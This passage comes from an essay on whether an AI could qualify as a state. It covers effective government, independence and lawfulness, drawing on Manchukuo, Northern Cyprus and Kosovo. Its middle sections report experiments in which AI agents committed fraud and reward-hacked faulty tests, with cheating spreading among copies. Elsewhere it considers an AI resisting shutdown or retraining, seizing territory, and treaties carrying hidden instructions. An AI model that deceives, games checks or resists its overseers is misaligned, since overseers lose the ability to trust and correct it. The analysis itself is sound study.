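However, the person who signs a law may not be the one who governs. Charles III assents to every act of the British parliament but doesn't decide what becomes law. On the island, a human council might likewise sign every law while the AI made all the decisions. Muammar Gaddafi reportedly said in 2011 that he held no office to resign from. Pavlopoulos reasons that he still kept a claim to be Libya's government because he commanded its armed forces.

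Disagreements between an AI and human officials show whether the AI governs or only advises. Suppose an island's magistrates confirmed all 400 judgments that an AI drafted last year. They may have agreed with every one, or they may have stopped reading them. A single rejection would be more informative. When a magistrate rejects a draft, the AI is an adviser if the police carry out the magistrate's version. If they carry out the AI's version instead, the AI governs and the magistrate's role is ceremonial.

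The residents' council also governs, with the AI as its civil service, if it could vote to replace the AI with another company's system and the officials would comply. An AI that decides thousands of cases under rules that humans write and can change is likewise a civil service, even if humans reverse few or none of its decisions.

Even if the AI has the last word, it still needs people to carry out its decisions. An island of 3,000 might have about ten police officers. David Hume observed that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who have only opinion to support them. This applies even more to a ruler without a body. Because the AI runs the power plant and the administration, it could cut off a household's electricity or freeze a bank account by itself, but it would need the officers, or very capable robots, to break up a fight or turn back a boat.

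Routine obedience is weak evidence of an AI's control, because most officials will follow most orders they already agree with. Better evidence would be an officer who arrests her own cousin on the AI's warrant, or a treasurer who withholds a payment that the whole council wants because the AI has not approved it. If the officers would leave the AI's service once the mainland government offered to keep paying their salaries, the AI's control depends on their needing it for their pay.

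A government can be effective despite some disobedience. If one officer refuses to enforce a fishing ban and the other nine enforce it and suspend her, the system has worked. If all ten refuse, the AI cannot enforce most of its rules. That would probably defeat a new claimant's case for statehood under the strict standard.

If the island were already an established state, it would survive even if everybody ignored the AI, as Somalia survived without an effective government. The question would be who its government was. On Pavlopoulos's account, a regime that took power outside the constitution can lose control and still keep its status, as long as no rival has taken control and no constitutional government claims office. An AI that everybody ignored could therefore remain the island's legal government for a while. On the same account, a regime that the constitution provides for keeps its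 status even against a rival in full control, provided that it is autonomous and maintains its claim.

### Is running copies of oneself governing?

The claimant made up of 50,000 copies has no officers who might resign. Its supporters would point instead to coordination among the copies. Some assign the work, set the rules and shut down copies that break them, which looks like a government from outside.

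Copies of an AI that all want the same thing are one agent controlling itself, and the coordinating copies are just part of how it organises its work. But if the copies want different things, or behave differently when nobody directs them, they can come into conflict, so rules and penalties have a purpose. Experiments can help show which description fits.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, let AI agents run five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, with jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator. Agents could draft laws at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70% of the vote to pass. The starting rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. An agent that ran out of energy died. In each of four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, so they were copies with different roles and memories. The fifth town mixed the models. Angelo (2026) reports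 the crime figure for the Grok town in Fortune.

| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | New constitutional articles | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 12 | Rose steadily for all 15 days |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 15 | 237 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None (all dead within four days) | 0 | 180 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 0 | Very few |

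The ten agents in the Claude town were copies of one model, but their interests conflicted because each had its own balance of credits to protect. The town looks like the best governed, but government also seems least necessary there, because the agents voted almost as if they had a single will. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. They also cheated one another over money. Akkil and colleagues compared the agents' messages with the record of their credits and confirmed 18 cases of fraud, the most of any town. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, when it still had some.

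These results come from one representative run of each town. Repeated runs had similar outcomes, though the exact numbers varied. Akkil and colleagues also chose cheap models to limit costs, so the best models from the same developers might have done better or worse.

A much larger study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), tested how far the behavior of identical copies can diverge. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct answer could pass. The agents had instructions not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test.

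When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and passed the automatic check, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights and the ban on cheating were the same throughout. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

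Several of the experiments in effect tested law enforcement among copies, and enforcement worked only partly. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent had a larger effect if it came early: 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it. The agents apparently judged what was allowed by what the system accepted.

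That depends on the model, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. If the 50,000 copies ran on that model and behaved as it did in this experiment, their coordinators would have nothing to punish.

The copies also differed mostly in what they had recently read, and a restart removed most of the drift. When agents went straight on to a second problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, against 32% of the others. When Vaid passed only the first agent's notes to a fresh copy, the 70% fell to 39%, barely above the 32% baseline. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Every agent was trying to get its code accepted, so those that cheated were not rebelling. The frauds in the Claude town are better evidence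 of conflicting interests, although the experimenters created those interests by giving each agent a separate balance.

Copies of an AI can therefore be governed if they last long enough to have their own affairs and something of their own to lose. Copies that stop after 20 minutes and keep nothing do not meet this condition. How the coordinators deal with disobedience also matters. If they delete a copy that breaks a rule and start a new one that has never thought of breaking it, they are doing maintenance rather than governing, because even a tyrant who kills dissidents can't replace them overnight with loyal adults.

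### What a simulated town leaves out

Even a well-governed population of copies would not show that an AI can control land. The agents in Emergence World never had to keep a rival out, because no foreign police could enter and no earlier government wanted the town back. The town ran on the company's computers, so only the company could have taken it from them.

The software also did much of the enforcing. The program blocked any agent that tried to vote outside the town hall, whatever the agent argued. An AI that runs an island's land registry could similarly enforce a few rules by refusing to record forbidden sales, but it could not make an unwilling seller move out.

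In the mixed town, the survivors passed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented and two agents published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. An observer who had read only the town's laws would have counted one inhabitant too many. A new state's laws are poor evidence that its government is effective, because they can include measures that were never carried out.

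The experiments in these towns also involved no humans, so they did not test whether ten police officers would obey an AI for years.

### Which of the claimants governs

The data-centre claimant does not have an effective government. Its rules bind the 60 technicians because they signed contracts, and its harshest penalty is dismissal. A technician could challenge a dismissal in the host country's courts, and the local police would investigate if a technician stole a server. The copies in the building may need governing, but the AI would be doing so on land under the host country's government.

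The claimant made up of copies also fails, because its coordinators have no place from which they can exclude anyone. They might make rules, enforce them and settle disputes among copies with different aims, as a guild or a church does for its members, but the police of 12 countries can seize the machines without the coordinators' permission. The hosts' power to switch the copies off may also destroy the AI's independence, but that hardly matters to this criterion.

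The island claimant could have an effective government run by an AI. The AI would need final authority over the council and magistrates, officers who obey it even when obeying is against their interests, and no mainland police on the island. These conditions would have to last for some years unless the mainland consented. If the council could overrule the AI and the police would follow the council, the island would still have an effective government and might still be a state, but the AI would not be governing it.

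## Independence and the capacity for foreign relations

An AI that can overrule the island's council might still take instructions from a foreign company or government. Lawyers usually address this under the fourth item in Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, "capacity to enter into relations with the other states", although the wording seems to describe diplomacy.

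### Two readings of the fourth criterion

Read literally, the criterion requires the legal power to make treaties, exchange ambassadors, and hold rights and duties under international law. But only states have this power in full, and they have it because they are states. One would therefore have to know whether the island was a state before applying a criterion meant to determine that. Related definitions have the same problem. The International Court of Justice once defined an international person as an entity that can hold international rights and duties and bring claims to protect its rights. *International Legal Personality* concedes that this definition may be "somewhat circular".

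Requiring only *some* legal power to deal with states would avoid the circularity, but too many entities would then meet the criterion. *The subjects of international law*, a textbook chapter, points out that international organisations and non-independent states can also enter into legal relations. The United Nations, for example, made a treaty with the United States in 1947 about its headquarters in New York.

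The same chapter offers a better reading, in which the essence of the capacity for foreign relations is independence. A state must be able to create legal relations with others as it sees fit. Pressure from a stronger country does not remove this ability, but an entity lacks it if someone else has the authority to decide. This reading makes the criterion testable, because one can check whether anyone else is entitled to give the entity orders.

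### The Austro-German customs union

The standard account of independence comes from a dispute over a customs union that Germany and Austria agreed to form in March 1931. Under Article 88 of the Treaty of Saint-Germain, the 1919 peace treaty, Austria could not give up its independence without the consent of the Council of the League of Nations, and it had to avoid any act that might compromise it. In 1922, when other countries rescued its finances, Austria also promised not to threaten its economic independence by granting any state exclusive advantages. Britain brought the customs union plan before the Council, which asked for a legal opinion.

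In *Régime douanier austro-allemand* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice found, by eight votes to seven, that the proposed customs union between Germany and Austria would break Austria's 1922 promise to protect its independence. By then the ruling mattered little, because the German and Austrian foreign ministers had dropped the plan two days earlier, as Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1931).

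The Court took Austria's independence to mean that Austria kept the "sole right of decision" in economic, political, financial and all other matters. The judges were interpreting Article 88 and expressly set aside the general legal definition of independence. Their wording would be far too strict as a general definition. France, for example, is an independent state even though the European Union sets its tariffs.

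The Italian judge Anzilotti agreed with the result in *Opinion individuelle de M. Anzilotti* but defined independence much more narrowly. A state is independent, he wrote, if it has over it "no other authority than that of international law". He contrasted this with dependent states such as protectorates, which are legally bound to submit to the will of a superior state. Without a relationship of that kind, there is no dependence in the legal sense, however much one country needs another. Treaty obligations, even very burdensome ones, do not end a state's independence unless they put it under another state's legal authority. Anzilotti still counted Austria as independent, although the peace treaties had restricted its economy and its army.

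Anzilotti also distinguished independence from liberty. Two states that form a customs union on equal terms both lose some liberty, since neither can set its tariffs alone, but neither gains the right to command the other. The union with Germany would therefore have left Austria independent. He still opposed it because Article 88 also forbade Austria to endanger its independence, and he treated the danger as a question of fact. Germany, which would annex Austria seven years later, had a far larger economy, many people in both countries wanted a political union, and Austria's economic life would probably have come to depend on Germany's. He thought a similar union with Czechoslovakia would probably have raised no difficulty.

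On this account, needing someone else's electricity or chips does not disqualify an AI, though it may be a sign of trouble to come. One way to apply the test is to ask what would happen if the AI refused a supplier's demand. If the supplier could only cut off supplies, the AI is in a weak bargaining position but is still independent. It fails the test if the supplier could lawfully force it to comply, because the supplier would then have authority over it.

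### Manchukuo

Anzilotti's test has a gap, because a government can take orders from abroad without being legally obliged to. The usual example is Manchukuo. *The subjects of international law* allows that a state may need some independence in fact as well as in law.

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and their army used it as a pretext to seize the region. In March 1932 Manchuria declared independence as Manchukuo, with Puyi, the last emperor of China, at its head. The League of Nations sent a commission under the Earl of Lytton to investigate. The Library of Congress's summary of the commission's report describes Manchukuo as a puppet state that the Japanese army had set up.

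On paper, Manchukuo met all the criteria in Article 1. It had about 30 million people, a large territory, ministries, a budget, a central bank and a foreign minister. In September 1932 it signed a protocol with Japan in which the two governments promised to respect each other's territorial rights. Manchukuo also confirmed all the rights that Japan and its subjects already held there, and Japan could station whatever troops the common defence required. Under Anzilotti's test, nothing in the protocol made Japan Manchukuo's legal superior.

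The Lytton Commission found that Japanese officials and advisers held the real power behind Manchukuo's Chinese ministers. These officials did not always agree with Tokyo, and some had acted fairly independently at first, but on important matters they increasingly had to follow the Japanese authorities. Japan could apply irresistible pressure at any time because its army occupied the country and Manchukuo depended on it to survive. According to *Japan in Manchuria*, a press report from February 1933, a League committee also found that the independence movement was not genuine and that only the presence of Japanese troops had made it possible.

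In its reply to the commission, the Japanese Government argued that many states everyone accepted as independent employed foreign officials, and that others had foreign troops on their soil. It added that the League had just decided that foreign troops did not bar a state from membership. It was probably referring to Iraq, which had joined that October with British air bases on its territory.

Japan was right on each point taken separately, but independence in fact is a matter of degree, and Manchukuo had almost none. Its ministers could not dismiss their Japanese officials, as a government that hires foreigners normally can, and they could not send the Japanese army home. The comparison with Iraq was harder for the League to answer, because Iraq was not very independent either. Britain occupied Iraq again in 1941, after politicians hostile to Britain took power in Baghdad.

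### Electricity, chips and servers

An AI depends on more outsiders than most governments do, but not all of them threaten its independence. The most obvious dependency is electricity. At full load, the data-centre claimant's 100-megawatt site would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly twice as much as Liechtenstein, a country of 40,000 people. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $70 million a year. If the supply stopped, diesel generators could keep the site running, but they would burn about 600,000 litres of fuel a day.

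An AI that depends on an outside supplier for electricity is vulnerable, but so are some recognised states. San Marino, which buys nearly all its electricity from Italy, and Monaco, which relies on France, are both members of the United Nations. If the AI were outside the supplier's country, it would be a large foreign customer with a weak bargaining position. But if it runs in a data centre inside that country, a regulator can order the utility to disconnect it, and this legal power matters more than how much the AI pays for electricity.

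The data centre would have to replace chips as they wear out or become obsolete. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and lasts five years, it would need about 10,000 replacements a year. No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone, so every government that wants them depends on foreign companies and other governments' export rules. An embargo would make the AI slower and weaker over time, but it would not put the AI under anyone's authority. The United States has kept an embargo on Cuba since the 1960s but does not govern it.

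Small states have no close equivalent to an AI's dependence on rented servers. Estonia keeps back-ups in Luxembourg, but its ministers are in Tallinn. If an AI claimed its own copies as its population, a cloud company that closed its accounts would switch off part of its government and, if copies count, part of its population. The company is only a supplier with a contract, but a court in its home country can order it to suspend an account or hand over the data on a server, and it has to obey. Qu and colleagues note that some hosts accept cryptocurrency, which helps an agent that can hardly open a bank account because it has no legal identity. Paying this way may help an AI avoid a government's attention, but it doesn't change the government's authority over the server.

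### The developer and the police

The developer's position most closely resembles that of the Japanese advisers in Manchukuo. A company that can retrain the AI can change its goals, and may then not need to give it any orders. This would be harder to detect than the control Lytton's commissioners investigated, because they could interview ministers and find out who overruled them. A retrained AI might sincerely report that it makes its own decisions, because the developer had already changed the goals behind them.

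The power to shut down an AI is a cruder form of control. A developer can use it to threaten the AI, which may give in, but the AI keeps its own aims and might refuse.

Having been trained by a developer need not rule out an AI system's independence, because every ruler is shaped by somebody. Many British prime ministers went to Eton, but the school does not govern Britain. The comparison holds only if the developer can no longer update the system, since a school cannot retrain a prime minister in office. Someone judging a claim to statehood should therefore find out who can install an update and whether the AI has ever successfully refused one.

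Another objection is that the developer is a company, while Anzilotti was concerned only with the authority of other states. Honduras remained a state in the early twentieth century despite the enormous influence of American banana companies, so private influence does not by itself end independence. But a government can often give orders to a company in its country, and these could include an order to change or stop a model. The developer's access would then give that government a way to direct the AI. And if the developer is deciding policy for itself, the AI is not governing, whatever the island's legal status.

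A state can legally impose its will on whoever is inside a building if its police can enter with a warrant, its courts can fine the operator and its tax office can send a bill. This is exactly what Anzilotti meant by subjection, even if the police have never come.

Small states accept a great deal from larger ones, but they do not accept this:

- Under its 2023 treaty with Australia, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with anyone else.
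- The Marshall Islands leaves its defence to the United States and receives a large part of its budget from it.
- Liechtenstein uses the Swiss franc and shares Switzerland's customs area. The League of Nations rejected its application in 1920, partly because it had handed over some of its sovereign powers, but the United Nations admitted it in 1990.

Each of these states agreed to its terms by treaty and can withdraw, but a data centre has no comparable way to end its host country's criminal jurisdiction over it.

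### Paying one's own bills

People who describe AI agents as "sovereign" often mean that the agents support themselves financially. Even if the data-centre AI earned enough to pay for its electricity, chips and technicians, its host country could tax it or close it down, as it could any profitable company.

Solvency does not make a state independent. Japan directed Manchukuo's central government, which still covered its costs in its first four months. According to the Japanese Government's reply to the Lytton Report, Manchukuo took in 9.3 million yuan and spent 9.1 million from March to June 1932.

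Transkei was one of the territories that South Africa declared independent under apartheid. According to *The subjects of international law*, South Africa at one time contributed perhaps 90% of Transkei's budget. The chapter adds that many states depend as heavily on aid, and that economic success would not have led other governments to recognise Transkei. Outside funding matters to independence when the funder can use it to control the state's decisions.

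Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements between copies of an agent and its developer, which can be judged in the same way. Each copy might keep its own digital wallet and all its earnings. The copies might instead share one wallet that the developer can empty, which would let the developer restrict their operation or reproduction. Or each copy might keep a private wallet but pay the developer part of any surplus, as a sort of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the last two arrangements to appear first, because developers profit from them.

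A copy that pays the tax is poorer but not necessarily under anyone's direction, much as a kingdom could pay tribute to a neighbour and still govern itself. The shared wallet threatens independence more, because the developer can make the copies' survival depend on their obedience.

### Who signs for an AI?

An independent government must also be able to make agreements that others can rely on. Most of the rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state's representative normally presents "full powers", a document in which the state's competent authority names a person to negotiate or sign for the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one. If somebody without authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

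The island claimant could get a treaty signed fairly easily. The drafters presumably meant only human beings by "person", but the AI could issue full powers to one of the 3,000 islanders, who would then sign in the ordinary way. A cautious treaty partner would probably insist on this, and would also want the island's constitution to show that the AI was the competent authority.

If an AI claiming statehood consists of 50,000 copies that can all use the same digital signature, outsiders cannot tell which copies are entitled to sign for it. One copy could promise a government that the AI will stay off its hospital networks while another sells a third party access to them. Human governments avoid this problem by telling each other who their foreign minister is. The copies could similarly publish a single signature for treaties and let only one office use it.

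The Vienna Convention also allows a state to escape a treaty if the other side obtained it by fraud, or by bribing or coercing the state's representative. If the representative were an AI, the other side might hide instructions in a draft treaty that the AI would read and follow. That would resemble fraud, and an AI government would have good grounds for rejecting the treaty. But it could also claim tampering to escape any treaty that turned out badly, and other governments might have no way to check.

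### Does the promise bind a later model?

Treaties bind states, and the person who signs is only a representative. In the *Tinoco* arbitration, Taft accepted that the regime's acts could bind Costa Rica after the regime had fallen. A treaty that the AI made for the island would therefore still bind the island after the AI was retrained, whether or not the new model counted as the same AI, or after an elected council had replaced it.

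The claimant made up of AI copies has no island for its promises to attach to. Each copy runs for 20 minutes and remembers nothing, so the claimant's supporters would have to show that the copies had formed an organisation that would still be bound by a promise after the copies that made it had stopped running. Good evidence would include public records of the organisation's commitments, a rule that later copies and later models inherit them, and money set aside for compensation.

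Even where the obligation clearly continues, the new model may not honour it. Human governments also break their predecessors' promises, but they usually change slowly and in public, and many judges and officials stay in their posts. Retraining could change every decision-maker in an AI government at once, without anyone outside knowing.

A treaty partner could check that the model had not been retrained by asking for a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if any of the weights did. The partner would still have to trust that the fingerprinted model was the one making the decisions. The model's conduct could also change without any change to its weights, since Vaid's identical agents cheated far more often once they had seen a teammate get away with it.

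To predict what the AI would do, the partner would also need to see its instructions and records, which few governments would agree to show. It would usually be easier to check whether the AI had kept an agreement. Inspectors can count fishing boats or visit a laboratory without knowing the government's intentions, and a neutral bank can hold a deposit that the AI loses if it breaks the agreement. States already use similar methods with governments they do not trust.

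### Following a treaty and being a party to one

AI systems might also help states keep their promises to each other. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that generally follow their principals' instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. For example, two governments could agree on limits for military AI and then each deploy only agents designed to respect them.

The proposal is meant to address the difficulty of making agreements about advanced AI. Checking compliance may require monitoring so intrusive that it reveals military or commercial secrets, and AI agents may find loopholes in the text. A treaty that the agents refuse to break would be partly self-enforcing, provided each government could verify how the other had built its agents.

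Such an agent would not be a party to the treaty. The proposal does not treat it as a "legal actor" with duties of its own, and rejects legal personhood for it as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. Its actions would count as those of the state that deployed it, so if an agent working for Norway exceeded a fishing quota agreed with Russia, Norway would be responsible. Norway could renegotiate the quota or withdraw from the treaty, but its agent could not.

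An AI's reliable compliance with treaties is not evidence that it has the capacity to make them. If a state concluded the treaties and built them into the AI, the compliance is evidence that the AI is under that state's direction.

An AI that already governed an island could have itself trained to refuse any breach of a treaty it had made, a kind of guarantee that no human president can give. On Anzilotti's account, a state remains independent even when it accepts a severe restriction by treaty. But the treaty partner would want assurance that the AI would not remove the restriction later, and the surest way to get it would be to control the AI's future training. An AI that gave a foreign government this control would be in the position of Manchukuo, which was formally independent but controlled by Japan.

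### The Order of Malta

Even if an AI overcame all these difficulties and other governments sent it ambassadors, this would not prove that it was a state. The Sovereign Military Order of Malta, a Catholic order that runs hospitals and relief work, has diplomatic relations with more than 110 states but is not generally considered a state itself. It ruled Rhodes and later Malta until Napoleon expelled it in 1798. Today it makes agreements with states, issues its own passports and has observer status at the United Nations. Italian courts have accepted that it has international legal personality.

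The Order is nevertheless not a state on the usual view, because it has no territory and its members are citizens of other countries. Its headquarters in Rome have privileges similar to an embassy's but stand on Italian soil. Taiwan governs an island of about 23 million people but has formal diplomatic relations with only about a dozen states. If statehood depended on the number of diplomatic relations, the Order would have a far better claim than Taiwan. Manchukuo would have had a fairly good claim too, since about twenty governments had recognised it by 1943, most of them Japan's allies or under the control of Germany or Japan.

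The Order of Malta is a more realistic model than any state for a landless AI claimant made up of copies. Governments could exchange envoys with such an AI because dealing with it was useful, and could accept that it had some international rights and duties. That status would depend on their willingness to grant it. The Order now depends on the same willingness, but it had ruled territory for centuries first.

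### Are the three claimants independent?

An AI that runs in a data centre and claims statehood is not independent, because the host country has authority over the site. That would still be true if the AI built its own power station and stockpiled ten years' worth of chips. The AI can make contracts, including with foreign governments, but it makes them under some country's law.

The copies claimant also fails the independence requirement, because every copy is subject to the law of the country where it runs. Spreading the copies across 12 countries does make the system hard to shut down. If they are spread evenly, losing one country would remove about 4,200 copies and the rest could carry on, but they would still be subject to the laws of the other 11 countries.

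The island claimant could be independent if the mainland has no remaining legal authority over the island, nobody abroad can retrain or stop the AI, and the AI runs on the island itself. If its servers were in another country, a judge there could issue a warrant that shut down the island's courts and administration. The island's own power plant removes one dependency. It may burn imported fuel, but so do plants in many island states.

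If the developer still has access to the AI, the islanders might protect the island's independence by having the police and the council ready to disconnect the AI as soon as it begins to follow instructions from abroad. The island would then be independent even though its AI was not, but only because humans rather than the AI had the final say in its government.

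## Whether it matters how the AI came to power

Suppose the island has its 3,000 residents, an administration that no outsider can overrule, and an AI that nobody abroad can retrain or stop. Lawyers still disagree about whether that is enough for statehood. Some hold that an entity that meets the criteria is a state however it came about. Others hold that it must also have come about lawfully, so an AI that took the island by force or against the residents' wishes would not have created a state, no matter how well it governed.

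### The case for the facts alone

Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* does not address how an entity acquired its population, territory or government. The omission was probably deliberate, since most of the countries represented at Montevideo had begun as rebellions against Britain, Spain or another ruler, which were crimes under that ruler's law.

The delegates also considered the use of force, but their remedy in Article 11 was to withhold recognition, and under Article 3 a state exists whether or not others recognize it. Together, the articles suggest that a state created by conquest would exist, but that the parties to the convention would have to refuse to recognize it.

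The treaty, however, dates from 1933, before the UN Charter banned the use of force between states in 1945 and before self-determination became a legal right over the following decades. This is why Crawford thought that effectiveness could not be the only basis for statehood. Otherwise, an invader could set up a government in a neighbour's province, wait until it was running smoothly, and claim that the province was now a state. In his view, an entity created by unlawful force, or in breach of a people's right of self-determination, is not a state even if its government is effective.

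### Northern Cyprus

The standard example is Northern Cyprus. In 1974 officers backed by the military junta in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus. Turkey then invaded, and its troops have held the northern third of the island ever since. On 15 November 1983 the Turkish Cypriot authorities declared an independent state there. It had a population, a territory, a parliament and courts.

Three days later the UN Security Council (1983), in *Security Council resolution 541*, called the declaration "legally invalid", asked for its withdrawal and called on all states not to recognise any Cypriot state except the Republic of Cyprus. Thirteen members voted in favour, Pakistan voted against and Jordan abstained. Turkey recognised the new entity anyway, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 550* (1984) objected to their exchange of ambassadors. Turkey is still the only state that recognises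 Northern Cyprus.

This supports Crawford less than it seems to. The Council's stated reason was that the declaration was incompatible with two 1960 treaties, one establishing the Republic of Cyprus and one guaranteeing it. The resolution does not mention the invasion. Northern Cyprus also relies so heavily on Turkish troops and money that it might not qualify as a state for lack of independence, even if lawfulness were not a condition. Southern Rhodesia, where a white-minority government held power for 14 years without foreign recognition, is harder to explain unless lawfulness matters.

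### The Kosovo opinion

A more general explanation came from a case about Kosovo. On 17 February 2008, 109 of the 120 members of Kosovo's assembly voted to declare independence from Serbia. The ten Kosovo Serb members and one member from the small Gorani community stayed away. At Serbia's request, the General Assembly asked for a legal opinion on whether the declaration complied with international law.

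The International Court of Justice (2010), in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)*, found that general international law contains no ban on declaring independence. The court rejected some governments' argument that the principle of territorial integrity implies such a ban, because the principle applies only between states and so does not bind people inside a country who want to leave it.

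The judges then had to explain why the Security Council had condemned the declarations of independence by Southern Rhodesia, Northern Cyprus and Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb entity. In paragraph 81 they said that these declarations were illegal because they were connected with "the unlawful use of force or other egregious violations" of general international law, particularly of *jus cogens*, the rules that no state may set aside even by agreement. They did not consider the declarations illegal for being unilateral.

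Paragraph 81 largely supports Crawford, but it concerns declarations of independence, and nobody had asked the judges whether Kosovo was a state. Someone who thinks the four facts suffice could accept that a declaration was void and still maintain that the entity behind it was a state. But it would be strange for the law to reject a declaration because of the force behind it and then accept the independence that the force had produced.

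An AI, or the islanders it governs, could therefore announce a new state without breaking international law, but the announcement would not be evidence that the state exists.

### Can the declaratory view include lawfulness?

Someone can call statehood a question of fact and still accept a legal condition, because the declaratory view denies only that statehood depends on recognition. It leaves open what statehood does depend on. Whether two people are married, for example, depends on whether one of them already had a spouse, but not on their neighbours' opinion. One can likewise find out whether an army crossed a border in 1974 without asking which governments approve of the result.

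The harder problem is who decides that an entity arose unlawfully. If the Security Council's rejection is the reason Northern Cyprus is not a state, its status depends on the votes of thirteen governments, which is very close to the constitutive view. A declaratory theorist must say that the declaration was already invalid when the Council rejected it, and that such a declaration would be invalid even if a permanent member vetoed the resolution. This position is consistent, but it requires anyone assessing a claim to judge its lawfulness even when the Council has not ruled on it.

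Those who think statehood depends only on the facts can also explain the resolutions by saying that Northern Cyprus is a state, but that others have a duty to treat it as if it were not. Non-recognition would then be a penalty. This view has some appeal, because forbidding governments to recognise a state seems pointless if the state does not exist. But such a ban does not imply that the state exists, just as an order not to register sham marriages does not imply that the marriages are real.

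The lawfulness condition better explains what states have done since 1945, provided it covers only the gravest breaches. A breach of the old country's constitution is not enough to rule out statehood, since nearly every contested secession involves one. A declaratory theorist can therefore ask, in addition to the Montevideo criteria, whether the entity arose through unlawful force or by overriding the right of the people there to decide their own status.

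### Grant, vote, purchase and seizure

An AI-run state could arise in several ways, and each helps with different criteria.

| Route | What it makes easier | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| An existing state grants land | Territory, government and independence | Population |
| Human residents vote to secede | Population and lawfulness | Territory, if the old state objects |
| The AI buys land | Nothing except ownership, unless a state also gives up sovereignty | All four criteria |
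| The AI or its allies seize land | Government, if they can keep control | Lawfulness |

A grant from an existing state helps most, because it removes the only state with a competing claim. Italy's treaty with the Holy See did this for Vatican City. Other governments accepted the Congo as a state, even though its government had little actual control, because Belgium had handed over power. The granting state has to actually give up its authority. No other state recognized Transkei or the other Bantustans, for example, after South Africa supposedly granted them independence.

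If a friendly government ceded the 2 square kilometres under the data-centre claimant, the AI would gain a territory but not a population, because the 60 people there would be contract workers. If the land were inhabited, the government would also need the inhabitants' agreement. In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands, the International Court of Justice found that Britain had acted unlawfully when it separated the islands from Mauritius before Mauritian independence, because the separation did not reflect the free and genuine will of the people concerned.

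**Secession by vote.** A vote of the 3,000 residents would be the best evidence that the new state respected their wishes, but it would not remove the mainland's claim to the island. In Montenegro and Iraqi Kurdistan, the old state's consent mattered far more than the size of the majority. In May 2006, 55.5% of Montenegro's voters chose to leave their union with Serbia, which had agreed to let them decide, and Montenegro joined the United Nations within six weeks. In September 2017, about 93% of voters in Iraqi Kurdistan chose independence. Iraq rejected the result, its forces retook the city of Kirkuk the next month, and no state recognised Kurdistan.

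If the mainland objected, the islanders might claim a right of "remedial secession", which is a right to leave a state that gravely mistreats them. Several governments made this argument for Kosovo. The International Court of Justice noted "radically different views" on whether the right exists and declined to settle the matter. The argument would help the islanders little if the mainland had treated them reasonably well.

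An AI that runs the island's administration would also run the referendum, so outsiders would have to check the electoral roll and count the votes. The ballot should ask separately whether residents want independence and whether they want an AI to govern them, because many might want one without the other.

**Purchase.** States have bought sovereignty over territory from each other. The United States paid Russia $7.2 million for Alaska in 1867, but the buyer was already a state. An AI that bought land from a private owner would get only property rights. If it paid a government to give up sovereignty over the land, the sale would amount to a grant, subject to the same conditions as any other.

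The nearest precedent is Sarawak, in Borneo, which the Sultan of Brunei put under the rule of James Brooke in the early 1840s. Brooke, an Englishman, had helped the Sultan against a rebellion and agreed to pay him a yearly sum. His family ruled Sarawak for about a century. Nobody asked the inhabitants whether they agreed to the transfer, and a government today could not lawfully sell an island along with its 3,000 inhabitants.

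Seizing power by force can give a claimant real control and keep rivals out, but it is the route most likely to make the claim unlawful. If a foreign army took the island and put the AI in charge, the case would resemble Manchukuo, and the ban on the use of force would clearly apply.

The law is less clear if no state is involved. The Charter's ban on force applies to states in their relations with each other, and people who win a war of independence have not broken it. Eritreans fought Ethiopia for thirty years and had a state by 1993, after a referendum that Ethiopia accepted. An AI that took over the island from outside would be in a different position, because the Eritreans were fighting over their own country and the AI would be imposing itself on the residents. That would very probably violate the residents' right of self-determination, and paragraph 81 covers serious violations other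 than force. If most of the residents backed the AI, comparing the takeover to a rebellion would be much fairer.

Seizing an empty site would not violate anyone's self-determination, but it would be a crime under the host country's law, and the police could take the site back.

### Could copies of an AI be a "people"?

The copies claimant might argue that its copies have their own right of self-determination. International law has no agreed definition of a people. Experts who met at UNESCO in 1989 suggested common features, including history, language, culture, ideology, economic life and a connection to a territory, along with a will to be a people. Copies of one AI would match closely in language and ideology, but they would have very little shared history and no territory.

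Being a people would not be enough either. Peoples generally have a right to a say in how they are governed, but only some have a right to a separate state. The Kosovo opinion confirms a right to independence for the peoples of non-self-governing territories, which are mostly colonies, and for peoples under "alien [foreign] subjugation, domination and exploitation".

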